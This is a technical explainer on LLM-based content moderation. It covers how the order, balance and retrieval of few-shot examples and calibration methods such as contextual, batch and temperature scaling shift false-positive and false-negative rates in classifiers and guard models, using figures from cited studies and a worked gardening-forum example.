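PLR starts by drawing random orders and testing them on labelled items. It gives each example a score that determines how early it tends to appear, and adjusts the scores so that the next round of orders resembles the best ones so far. With Qwen2.5-7B, most of the gain came from one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where accuracy rose from 71.5% to 80.9%. On film reviews, accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 91.4%.

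Li and colleagues found that a random search of 16 to 32 orders of a classification prompt was enough to reach 98% of the accuracy of the best of 128 orders. About 250 labelled items were enough to choose between them. This is a modest gain over picking one order at random, because the orders were similar in accuracy to begin with. If accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a randomly chosen order already reaches about 94% of the best one's accuracy.

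For moderation, 250 labelled items would be too few if a team drew them at random. If 1% of posts were harmful, the sample would contain only two or three harmful posts, so the search could barely measure how often each order makes the model miss them. The best order for one dataset may also not work well on another. Li and colleagues took the best order for one set of mathematics problems and used it on another set, where it did no better than an average order.

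### Alternating the classes

If one fixed pattern worked everywhere, there would be no need to search for a good order. Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, looked for such a pattern in almost 10,000 runs with three models. The four datasets cover emotions in tweets, sarcasm, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Every class had the same number of examples. The examples either alternated between classes or came in blocks, with the classes ordered from most common to rarest or the reverse.

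| Order of the examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest to rarest, alternating | 0.741 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
| Commonest to rarest, in blocks | 0.714 | 0.793 | 0.784 |
| Rarest to commonest, alternating | 0.715 | 0.781 | 0.784 |
| Rarest to commonest, in blocks | 0.720 | 0.778 | 0.783 |
| Random | 0.726 | 0.786 | 0.786 |

Alternating examples from the most common class to the rarest gave the best average F1 in both Llama models, while blocks were slightly better in Mixtral. The lead over a random order was at most 1.5 points. For the smaller Llama model, most of that lead came from the sarcasm data, and would be about half a point without those data. Three of the datasets also have classes of nearly equal size, and in one the classes are exactly equal, so ordering them from most common to rarest has little meaning there. These results are weak evidence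 for using the alternating pattern in moderation.

Giving each class the same number of examples had a clearer effect. Only 8.7% of the tweets about emotions express optimism. When Szczęsny and colleagues switched from randomly drawn examples to equal numbers from each class in random order, the F1 for optimism rose from 0.568 to 0.618 in the smaller Llama model, from 0.439 to 0.497 in Mixtral, and from 0.619 to 0.628 in the larger Llama model. Putting the optimistic examples in a block at the end raised it a little further in all three.

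In the GermEval study, by contrast, proportional examples had the higher F1, but that F1 was an average over both classes, and every proportional prompt contained one harmful example. A random draw can miss the rare class entirely. If 8.7% of the pool is optimistic, about 69% of random sets of four and 34% of random sets of twelve contain no optimistic tweet. Part of the gain from equal numbers may therefore come from including any examples of the rare class.

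### Many posts in one prompt

Order can also matter among the posts that a model has to judge. To save money, a platform might put many posts in one prompt so that it sends the policy only once. Unlike the examples, these posts have no labels, so the model has to supply them.

*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested an extreme version in which the model reads 2,000 items and says which of two labels is more common, for instance whether most reviews are positive. In each set, 1,100 items had one label and 900 had the other. The items were so easy that a model working through all of them should almost never get the majority wrong.

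Accuracy depended heavily on order in all fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of DeepSeek-V4. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders was 40 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 91 for Gemma 4 26B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 rarely gave a valid answer, so their gaps mean little. Models generally did best when the majority came first, and more than half did worst when it was in the middle.

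The likely reason is that the models' reasoning stopped before the end of the list. Chen and colleagues examined the written reasoning behind 222 wrong answers, and 72% of it dealt mainly with consecutive items from the beginning, usually stopping within the first 200. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mentioned every item by number in 18 cases and answered correctly in all of them. Instructions to consider all the items, or to count them in groups, did not consistently help.

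A moderation team could run into this problem when asking a model whether an account is mostly abusive. An account with 900 harmless posts followed by 1,100 abusive ones might pass as mostly harmless, while the same posts in the opposite order would not. This bias toward earlier posts is the opposite of recency bias, so a team can't predict how a model will treat a long list of posts from how it responds to the order of examples.

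Asking for a separate verdict on each post in a batch seems much safer. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight models label 3,962 tweets in batches of up to 1,000. The tweets discuss content moderation, and the models sorted them by relevance, topic and opinion, not by whether they broke a rule. Six of the eight lost less than two points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt. With 250 or more tweets per prompt, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini lost 27 to 36 points.

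Models that label several texts in one prompt sometimes give unusable answers, which are easier to notice than a biased verdict. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that average F1 changed little when models labelled ten political texts per prompt. But on one task, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72% of the items, and on another, GPT-5.5 did so for 68%.

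Batching could be riskier than these averages suggest when harmful posts are rare. As a model works through a batch, its earlier verdicts become part of the text it is continuing, much like labelled examples. After 60 "safe" verdicts, it might be more likely to label a borderline post "safe" too. Pipal and colleagues could not have seen much of this effect, because their tweets were fairly evenly split, with 59% relevant.

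*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested a similar situation, in which a model judges items one after another in the same conversation. Across twelve models, a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts changed the probability of the next verdict by about five percentage points. The shift was about twice as large for items the model was already unsure about. It was no larger after 50 verdicts than after five, and it did not depend on where in the conversation the one-sided verdicts appeared.

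Content moderation was one of three subjects in the test, and its result was the least certain, with a confidence interval that just reached zero. The direction of the shift is also unclear. Temkit describes it as a shift toward the earlier verdicts, but by the paper's own formula the negative average score would mean a shift away from them. Either way, Temkit advises starting a new conversation for each item, which removes the influence of earlier verdicts but means paying to send the policy and examples every time.

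## Can contextual calibration remove the bias?

Contextual calibration estimates a prompt's bias and divides it out, using no labelled posts beyond the examples. It worked well when GPT-3 classified film reviews. It is less reliable in moderation because it treats an input without content as neutral, while many safety classifiers rate an empty post as almost certainly safe.

### The method with numbers

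Say the gardening forum wants to know how far its four examples push the model towards "safe" or "unsafe". Zhao and colleagues would replace the post with "N/A" and see what the model answers:

1. With "N/A" as the post, the model gives "unsafe" 30% and "safe" 70%. A neutral prompt would have given 50% each.
2. With a real post, the model gives "unsafe" 40% and "safe" 60%.
3. Dividing each probability by the one for "N/A" gives 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33 for "unsafe" and 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 for "safe".
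4. Rescaling these two numbers so that they sum to one gives "unsafe" 1.33 / 2.19 = 61%.

The system now flags the post. A post scored at 30% would come out at 50%, so this calibration has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 50% to 30%. It adds 0.85 to every post's log-odds. Like any change of threshold, it can remove an offset but can't improve the separation between harmful and harmless posts. Tuning the threshold on labelled data could also remove the offset, but contextual calibration doesn't need labelled data.

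Contextual calibration also takes little extra compute when every post gets the same examples, because the model has to classify "N/A" only once. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for "N/A" and two other inputs, an empty string and a marker for a missing word.

### What it did for GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues reported gains in accuracy of up to 30 percentage points. These are the average accuracies on film reviews, before and after calibration:

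| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.2%, 71.4% | 71.6%, 75.8% |
| 1 | 67.3%, 79.1% | 93.3%, 94.7% |
| 4 | 59.1%, 79.9% | 93.6%, 94.3% |
| 8 | 54.0%, 82.0% | 95.6%, 95.3% |

Calibration helped the small model a lot, but the large model had little room to improve once its prompt included an example. Calibration also made the choice of examples matter less. On one task, judging whether one text follows from another, the large model's accuracy with four examples had a standard deviation of 19.4 points across different sets of examples. Calibration reduced this to 6.7.

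The gain from calibration depended on the content-free input. In a test on film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% after calibrating with the word "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. All three inputs improved accuracy, but they clearly don't all measure the same offset.

These results are from 2021, and the film reviews were half positive and half negative, which suits a method that pulls the model towards an even split.

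### Why "N/A" may not be neutral

"N/A" is neither a good review nor a bad one, so 50% is a sensible target for film reviews. But an empty post on the gardening forum doesn't insult anyone, so the correct verdict is "safe", and a good moderation model should give "N/A" a low probability of "unsafe" even if its prompt has no offset. Contextual calibration would treat this correct judgement as a bias and lower the threshold.

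"N/A" can mislead a model in other tasks too. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, tested Google's PaLM 2 models on whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence were "N/A", the model leaned towards saying they matched, probably because the two texts were identical. Contextual calibration corrected for this bias even though the model didn't show it on real items, and the smaller model's accuracy on the task fell from 81.2% to 56.9%. Across all thirteen tasks, the method lowered this model's average accuracy from 66.2% to 62.4% but raised the larger model's from 75.2% to 77.8%.

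Calibration can also remove a bias the team wants. Suppose a team switches to proportional examples to reduce wrongful flags, and the probability of "unsafe" for "N/A" falls from 30% to 12%. Contextual calibration would then lower the threshold from 30% to 12%, and many of the wrongful flags would return.

### Random words from the platform's own posts

In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found a bias that "N/A" doesn't reveal. They gave GPT-J, a model from 2021, random words from a dataset in which about half the tweets were hateful. The model assigned "hate" a probability of 95%. With random English words, it favored neither "hate" nor "neutral". The vocabulary of the tweets was enough to make GPT-J favor the label "hate".

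Their method, domain-context calibration, uses such jumbles in place of "N/A". It collects unlabelled texts from the task (about 50 are enough), draws as many random words from them as an average text contains, and records the model's probabilities for each label. It repeats this twenty times, averages the probabilities, and divides the model's scores for real texts by those averages, as before. If the jumbles average 95% "hate", a tweet must originally score above 95% to be labelled "hate", and one that scored 90% is adjusted to 32%.

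Fei and colleagues tested this with few-shot prompts on three sets of tweets, labelled for hate, offensive language and irony. Although irony isn't a moderation category, this is the closest published test of contextual calibration with few-shot moderation prompts. The table gives the average F1 over the classes, in percent:

| Model | Examples | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
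| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3 | 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

Contextual calibration made GPT-J worse in every row of the results table. It lowered GPT-3's F1 by about 15 points when the prompt had no examples and raised it by only about two points with 8 or 16 examples. On the hate data, GPT-J labeled most tweets hateful both with and without contextual calibration. Domain-context calibration made the predictions more even, so it must have reduced wrongful flags and probably increased misses, though Fei and colleagues report F1 and not these two error rates.

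These prompts contained no policy or other instructions. When Fei and colleagues added a short task instruction for a later, instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, domain-context calibration raised F1 only from 64.1 to 68.1, and contextual calibration lowered it to 56.7. The benefit of calibration could be even smaller for a current model with a detailed policy.

Calibrating with random words from a platform's own posts could also do harm if few of those posts are harmful. Random words from a gardening forum are mostly harmless, so a model might give them a 3% probability of "unsafe". Calibration would then lower the threshold for "unsafe" to 3%, even though the prompt had introduced no bias.

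### Averages over unlabelled posts

Batch calibration uses real, unlabelled items instead of an artificial input. Zhou and colleagues run the model on a batch of these items, average the probabilities for each label, and divide each item's probabilities by those averages. With two labels, an item gets a given label if its probability for that label is above the batch average.

With one example per class, this calibration raised average accuracy on the thirteen tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% for the smaller PaLM 2 model and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger one. Around ten unlabelled items were enough for good results. After calibration, reordering the examples made little difference to accuracy.

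None of these tasks was moderation, and the method works poorly when one class is rare. Suppose the forum's posts have an average "unsafe" probability of 5%, because nearly all of them are harmless. The threshold then falls to 5%. A post with an "unsafe" probability of 10% scores 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 for "unsafe" and 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95 for "safe", which rescales to 68% "unsafe". The system flags the post, although the model originally gave "safe" nine times the probability of "unsafe".

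The earlier bell-curve illustration shows what this could do to the error rates:

| Harmful posts | Offset of the prompt | Threshold from batch calibration | False-positive rate, before and after | False-negative rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 9.1%, 9.1% | 9.1%, 9.1% |
| 50% | +1 | 62% | 25.2%, 16.3% | 2.3%, 4.6% |
| 1% | 0 | 20% | 9.1%, 34.7% | 9.1%, 1.2% |
| 1% | +1 | 33% | 25.2%, 41.7% | 2.3%, 0.7% |

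When half the posts are harmful, batch calibration removes only part of the offset, because an offset hardly changes probabilities that are already close to 0 or 1, so the average moves less than the offset does. When 1% are harmful, batch calibration increases wrongful flags even if the prompt already leans towards "unsafe" and needs a higher threshold. On the platform with 100,000 posts, calibrating a prompt that had no offset would add about 25,000 wrongful flags and catch about 80 more harmful posts.

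If the team knows the true share of harmful posts, it can aim for that share instead of an even split. Zhou and colleagues also propose adjusting the strength of the correction. At half strength, an average of 5% would lower the threshold to 19% instead of 5%. But choosing the strength requires labelled items, and on their thirteen tasks, adjusting the strength raised average accuracy by only one percentage point over ordinary batch calibration.

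### When every post gets different examples

If software retrieves new examples for each post, the offset can change with each post. Contextual calibration would then have to run its content-free inputs again every time, which multiplies the computation. Tan and colleagues developed Surprise Calibration for this situation, using their finding that an example shifts the model's prior more when its label is unexpected.

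As the model reads the prompt, it computes a probability for each label just before it reaches an example's label. If it gives "unsafe" a probability of 20% and the example is labeled unsafe, the surprise is −ln 0.20 = 1.61. At 90%, it would be only 0.11. A small neural network takes these values in order, along with the matching values for the other label, and estimates how far the set of examples has shifted the prior. The system then corrects the verdict by that amount.

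The small network has to learn this from labelled items. Once trained, it needs no extra calls to the language model, because the model already produces the surprise values when it processes the prompt.

Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on eight tasks with three retrieved examples per item. The nearest to moderation was spotting spam comments on YouTube:

| Accuracy | Spam, 3B model | Spam, 7B model | Eight tasks, 3B | Eight tasks, 7B |
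|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 86.5% | 87.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Contextual, redone for every item | 78.8% | 84.2% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| Batch, one average for all items | 86.7% | 88.5% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Batch, redone for every item | 77.0% | 80.9% | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| Surprise Calibration | 90.6% | 90.6% | 78.7% | 81.0% |

Redoing contextual or batch calibration for every item lowered accuracy on spam by 3 to 9 points. A likely reason is that the mix of labels among retrieved examples is evidence about the item's label, as with the YouTube titles, and calibrating each prompt separately removes this evidence along with the bias. Surprise Calibration learns from labelled items how much to correct, so it can keep the evidence.

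These are accuracies, so they don't show whether wrongful flags or misses fell. A team with enough labels to train the small network could instead use them to tune a threshold, which is simpler. Surprise Calibration is worth using only if it beats that method, which it might do if the offset differs greatly between posts.

### A different aim: making confidence match accuracy

Most research on calibrating moderation models has another goal, which is confidence calibration. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 verdicts, about 90 of them should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

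ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy of bin b − average confidence of bin b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 200 verdicts. For 150 of them, its average confidence is 97% and 81% are right, a gap of 16 points. For the other 50, its average confidence is 70% and 62% are right, a gap of 8 points. The ECE is 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 8 = 14 points.

A model can have a low ECE and still make unacceptable errors. If 1% of posts are harmful, a model that gives every post a 1% chance of being harmful has an ECE of zero but catches none of the harmful posts. Of the five models ranked in Hu's benchmark, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, but missed more harmful content than the others. Llama-3.1-8B, which flags nearly everything, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

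The standard tool for confidence calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every post's log-odds by the same positive number T. With T = 2, a post at 90% (log-odds of 2.2) becomes 75% (log-odds of 1.1). A post at 50% has log-odds of 0, so it doesn't move, and every other post stays on the same side of 50%. No verdict therefore changes at a threshold of 50%, but some would at a threshold of 70%. With T = 2, a post at 80% falls to 67%, so the system no longer flags it.

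Temperature scaling can't undo the bias that the examples introduce. If an offset of +1 has pushed a harmless post from 40% to 64%, a temperature of 2 brings it down to 57%, so the post is still wrongly flagged. Hu fitted one temperature for each of the six general-purpose models and cut their expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. OLMo-2-7B would therefore miss just as many harmful items, though its confidence would be better calibrated.

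### Nine guard models

Liu and colleagues compared temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration on their nine guard models and twelve datasets. Six of the models can classify users' prompts to a chatbot, and contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of those six. For Llama Guard, the average fell from 28.5% to 25.8%, but for WildGuard, the exception, it rose from 14.4% to 24.1%.

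They used a single space as the content-free input. They also report how likely each model considered it to be safe, which gives the threshold that contextual calibration would set. Two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts, so the last column below averages the reported ECE over the other five:

| Guard model | "Unsafe" probability for a space (the new threshold) | ECE on all seven datasets, before and after | ECE on the five mixed datasets, before and after |
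|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 24.5% | 28.5%, 25.8% | 19.7%, 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1.1% | 22.9%, 20.0% | 20.7%, 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 16.1%, 15.4% | 19.2%, 19.9% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 70.6% | 22.7%, 21.7% | 19.7%, 15.2% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 46.9% | 22.0%, 21.8% | 15.5%, 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 0.5% | 14.4%, 24.1% | 18.1%, 33.7% |

WildGuard gave a space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so calibration lowers its threshold for flagging prompts as unsafe to 0.5%. A prompt that it originally gave a 2% chance of being unsafe comes out at 80%. Calibration therefore probably makes WildGuard flag a great many harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues don't report error rates after calibration, but their results on individual datasets support this inference. On the two datasets with only harmful prompts, where flagging everything is correct, WildGuard's ECE fell from 4.4% to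 0.2% and from 6.3% to 0.1%. It rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of the prompts are harmless, and from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where 87% are harmless.

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its share of wrong verdicts is at least as large as its ECE. Under that assumption, at least 58.7% of WildGuard's verdicts on OpenAI's dataset would be wrong after calibration. If it also missed almost no harmful prompts, as the datasets with only harmful prompts suggest, it would have flagged roughly 85% or more of the harmless ones.

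The reverse happened with Aegis Guard Defensive. Given only a space as input, it assigned a higher probability to "unsafe" than to "safe", so calibration raised its threshold for an "unsafe" label to about 71%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) then fell on OpenAI's dataset and ToxicChat but rose on both datasets that contain only harmful prompts.

The averages over seven datasets therefore make contextual calibration look more effective than it would be on ordinary traffic. On the five mixed datasets, it clearly helped only Llama Guard and Aegis Guard Defensive. Apart from Aegis Guard Permissive, these were the two models least certain that an input containing only a space is safe. Aegis Guard Permissive was already near 50% and hardly changed.

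Batch calibration failed in the opposite way to the rare-harm example on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains 100 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. The average "unsafe" probability there is high, so the threshold rises. ECE rose for all six models, including from 4.4% to 25.2% for WildGuard. Liu and colleagues suspect that the uneven mix of labels in the test sets caused this.

Contextual calibration raised the ECE of seven of the nine guard models when they judged a chatbot's replies instead of users' prompts. One reason may be that a model's bias depends on the request that comes before the reply. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank reply to a blank request a 98.8% probability of being safe. After harmful requests, that probability averaged only 16.4%, so no single correction fits both cases.

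Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on prompts by at most two points. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one dataset and used it on all the others. Scaling worked better when they fitted the temperature on data from the same source as the test data.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether calibration undoes the effect of few-shot examples. They gave each guard model its usual instructions, did not vary the balance or order of any examples, and measured confidence instead of false-positive and false-negative rates. Their results do show that a content-free input can be a very poor reference point for a safety classifier, and adding examples would not obviously fix that.

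When a team replaces some examples, it might still use the change in the model's response to a blank post to adjust its threshold. Suppose a threshold of 50% worked well with the old examples. If the new ones lower the model's probability of "unsafe" for "N/A" from 2% to 1%, the log-odds fall by 0.7, and lowering the threshold to 33% would cancel that shift. This assumes that the new examples shift blank posts and real ones by the same amount, but a blank post doesn't have to be neutral. No published study seems to have tested this.

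### Newer guard models

In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried contextual calibration on a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. The tests covered records of AI agents' actions and content that the model had to judge against a written policy. Without calibration, the average expected calibration error was about 30%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 18.5% and contextual calibration to 15.3%. A method that trains the model to be less overconfident did best, at 7.9%.

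Contextual calibration seems to have changed few verdicts here. On the three benchmarks, its F1 scores are within 0.3 points of those with temperature scaling, which can't change any verdicts at a threshold of 50%. Wrongful flags and misses could still have shifted without changing F1 much. This model's verdict comes from an extra layer trained to separate safe from unsafe content, whereas a prompt-based classifier uses the probabilities of label words. Pham and colleagues also didn't vary any examples.

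Overconfidence remains a problem in other recent guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classify content well, but their confidence scores are less reliable than those of its own model, which has an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.75%.

Guard models that reason before answering are harder to calibrate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares one with a guard model that outputs only a label. Scaling with a single temperature reduced the label-only model's expected calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. But 99.8% of the reasoning model's scores were at zero or one. Dividing such scores by the model's score for "N/A", or moving the threshold, changes almost nothing. With wrongful flags limited to 1% of harmless items, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

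### When the probabilities are hidden

All of these methods need the probabilities of the label words, and some commercial models don't provide them. Pham and colleagues could not calculate an ECE for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this reason, and Hu had the same problem with gpt-5.4-mini. The written verdict is not enough, because if a model answers "safe" to "N/A", the probability of that answer could be 51% or 99.5%, which would lead to very different thresholds.

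A team could ask the model to state its confidence. In Hu's benchmark, stated confidence was better calibrated than the label probabilities for every model that had both. But the models rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse for a threshold of 5%.

Another option is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the true probability of "unsafe" is 40%, twenty answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, but they take twenty queries instead of one. That might be practical for "N/A", which needs only one estimate per prompt, but hardly for every post on a platform.

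## Is it better to pick new examples for each post?

A team can try to choose better examples instead of correcting the scores afterwards. It can use one static set for every post or retrieve new examples for each post from a labelled pool. On the GermEval tweets, retrieval worked little better than choosing at random, and worse than one well-chosen static set. Retrieval does much better when the pool contains near-copies of the post being judged.

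### One pool, several selections

Suppose a member of the gardening forum writes "I was an idiot to plant mint in open ground." The post insults nobody except its author, so it is harmless under the forum's policy. The forum wants four examples from this pool of eight:

| | Post | Label | Word overlap (BM25) | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only an idiot like you would plant mint in open ground. | unsafe | 8.6 | 0.82 |
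| B | You idiot, mint belongs in a pot. | unsafe | 3.1 | 0.58 |
| C | An idiot could see that you drowned those roses. | unsafe | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| D | Nobody here likes you, so take your begonias elsewhere. | unsafe | 0 | 0.15 |
| E | My own stupid fault, the ivy has eaten the fence. | safe | 0 | 0.66 |
| F | Mint spreads fast, so I grow mine in a bucket. | safe | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| G | Those tomatoes look terrible. Have you tried less water? | safe | 0 | 0.30 |
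| H | When should I prune a climbing rose? | safe | 1.4 | 0.35 |

BM25 is a formula from search engines that scores the words two texts share. Rare words count for more, and so do matches in short texts:

score = Σ w × 2.5f / (f + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × L / average L))

w = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The sum runs over the words of the new post. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the pool post, L is that post's length in words, N is the size of the pool and n is the number of pool posts with the word. Post B shares "idiot", "mint" and "in" with the new post. Each word occurs in three of the eight posts, so each has a weight of 0.94. B is short, which multiplies the total by 1.11 and gives 3.1. BM25 would choose A, B, F and C, three harmful examples and one harmless one.

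Embedding similarity compares meanings. A small model turns each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The similarities in the table are invented. Post E shares no words with the new post, but it ranks second because its author also admits a gardening mistake. This method would choose A, E, F and B, two from each class.

Coverage means choosing examples that together match as much of the new post as possible. Once example A has covered "idiot", "mint" and "open ground", adding B contributes almost nothing, while adding E covers the self-blame. Bonagiri and colleagues chose examples this way, using BM25, embeddings or BERTScore to measure the match. BERTScore pairs each word of the new post with the most similar word in the example and adds up the similarities.

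Diversity ignores the new post. The software sorts the pool into clusters and takes one post from each, perhaps C, D, E and H.

Any of these methods can also run separately within each class to force a balance. With BM25, the forum would get A and B from the harmful posts and F and H from the harmless ones, skipping C even though it scores higher than H.

### A vote by the nearest neighbours

When BM25 picks the examples and the classes aren't forced to balance, the prompt for the harmless post about mint contains three insults and one harmless example. As with the YouTube titles, the class balance changes from post to post. A model that leans towards the majority label in its examples then acts partly as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an item the most common label among the items most like it.

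This helps when similar posts usually have the same label. In the GermEval study, Gnadt and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour baseline that copied the label of the most similar tweet. It missed 64% of harmful tweets and wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless ones, while copying the label of a random tweet would have missed 87% and wrongly flagged 13%. The baseline's F1, again averaged over both classes, was 0.644, which was higher than most results from the three weaker language models.

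The vote hurts accuracy when a harmless post uses the same words as harmful ones. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example *How can I not bomb the test at school?* A search for similar words could retrieve bomb threats as the examples for this post. Suppose the model would give the post in the mint example a 40% chance of being unsafe with balanced examples. If three harmful examples out of four add 0.69 to the log-odds, as in the earlier Bayesian illustration, the probability rises to 57% and the system flags the post.

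Some systems leave the verdict entirely to the vote. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote. It searches 40,000 past cases for the 16 most similar to the new post. Each of these casts one vote for its own label if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case. Cases whose harm is only implied get higher thresholds, so that the system doesn't flag harmless posts that merely resemble them. For instance, if post A's threshold were 0.90, it could not vote on the mint post, because their similarity is only 0.82. If no case reaches its threshold, a person decides.

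The company can change the policy by relabelling the cases, without changing the models. Lu and colleagues report that the system has higher precision and recall than zero-shot prompts, fixed examples, fine-tuning and other retrieval methods. However, a model trained on 100,000 annotated posts must first summarise each post for the search.

Balancing the retrieved examples fixes how many come from each class, but not how much each one influences the classifier. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a classifier from Meta that always retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. The classifier is a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned to use such examples. To test how closely it followed the examples, they swapped every label in the example library and removed the written explanations. Each prompt still had two examples of each class, but the ones most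 like a harmless item were now labeled "unsafe".

| | Original labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.04% | 99.5% |
| False-negative rate | 0% | 12.3% |

The model followed the false labels for nearly all harmless items but for only an eighth of harmful ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's safety training, which had already taught it what harmful content looks like. If the same pattern holds for single errors, a harmless post wrongly labelled "unsafe" in the library is more dangerous than a harmful one labelled "safe". A general-purpose model not trained to follow retrieved examples might follow them less closely.

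### Does similarity reduce over-sensitivity?

Language models often flag posts because they mention a vulnerable group or contain a hostile word. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether better examples help. They used Qwen2.5-7B and a dataset of hate speech that is mostly indirect. Their results include recall for each class, so both error rates follow directly:

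| Examples in the prompt | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Over-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 24.0% | 17.6 |
| Eight at random | 32.1% | 24.3% | 16.0 |
| Eight nearest by BM25 | 25.6% | 25.3% | 10.0 |
| Eight, same target group first | 25.3% | 26.6% | 8.9 |
| Eight, adaptive choice | 22.6% | 22.3% | 9.4 |

Random examples hardly changed the results. Compared with random examples, those most similar to the post cut wrongful flags by about a fifth, while misses rose by one percentage point. Kim and Lee don't describe balancing the labels among these similar examples, so part of this gain could come from the majority label among them.

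Their third method first guesses which group a post is about, then looks for both hateful and harmless examples about the same group. A post about discrimination against Hindus might then appear beside a harmless remark about Hindus instead of a slur that happens to share its other words. These examples may otherwise have little in common with the post, so the adaptive method goes back to BM25 when their similarity scores are low and the model's explanation also relies on a quoted phrase of one to three words. This was the only method to reduce both errors compared with random examples. It therefore separated the classes better, raising d′, the measure from the GermEval discussion, from about 1.16 to 1.51.

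"Over-sensitivity" here means recall minus precision for hateful posts. It is zero whenever the number of flags equals the number of hateful posts, even if many of the flags are wrong, so the group-based method has the best over-sensitivity score in the table although the adaptive method made fewer errors of both kinds.

Kim and Lee compared BM25 with an embedding model. From their reported scores, the false-positive rate comes to 25.6% with BM25 and 25.5% with embeddings, while embeddings missed more hateful posts (28.9% against 25.3%). These results don't show the problem Kim and Lee warn about, that BM25 can react too strongly to toxic words because it matches words and not meanings. But an average over all harmless posts could hide a problem with the few that contain hostile words.

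### Harmless posts that look harmful

HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences, contains many such cases. Its 1,165 harmless sentences include ones that deny hating a group or that quote hate speech in order to condemn it. Bateni (2026), in *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, ran three models with two to three billion parameters on it, with and without examples. Across all 36 combinations of model, definition and examples, they wrongly flagged 32.4% of the harmless sentences and missed 4.1% of the hateful ones. Some kinds of harmless sentence were much harder than others:

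| Harmless sentence | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Abuse of a person, but not as a member of a protected group | 77% |
| Abuse of an unprotected group, such as a profession | 66% |
| Condemnation of hate speech that quotes it | 62% |
| Slur that a group has reclaimed for itself | 36% |
| Denial of a hateful statement | 21% |
| Profanity without hate | 16% |

The first row shows that whether a post counts as "harmless" depends on the policy. The gardening forum would want its classifier to flag abuse of an individual, but HateCheck counts that flag as an error because its definition of hate speech covers only protected groups.

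Bateni compared prompts with eight examples chosen at random, for diversity, or for being nearest to the post being classified. Each set had four examples from each class, in alternating order. Average F1 was 80.7% without examples, 81.4% with random examples, 81.9% with diverse ones and 90.0% with the nearest. The best combination used the nearest examples and no written definition, and had a false-positive rate of 7.9% and a false-negative rate of 3.6%.

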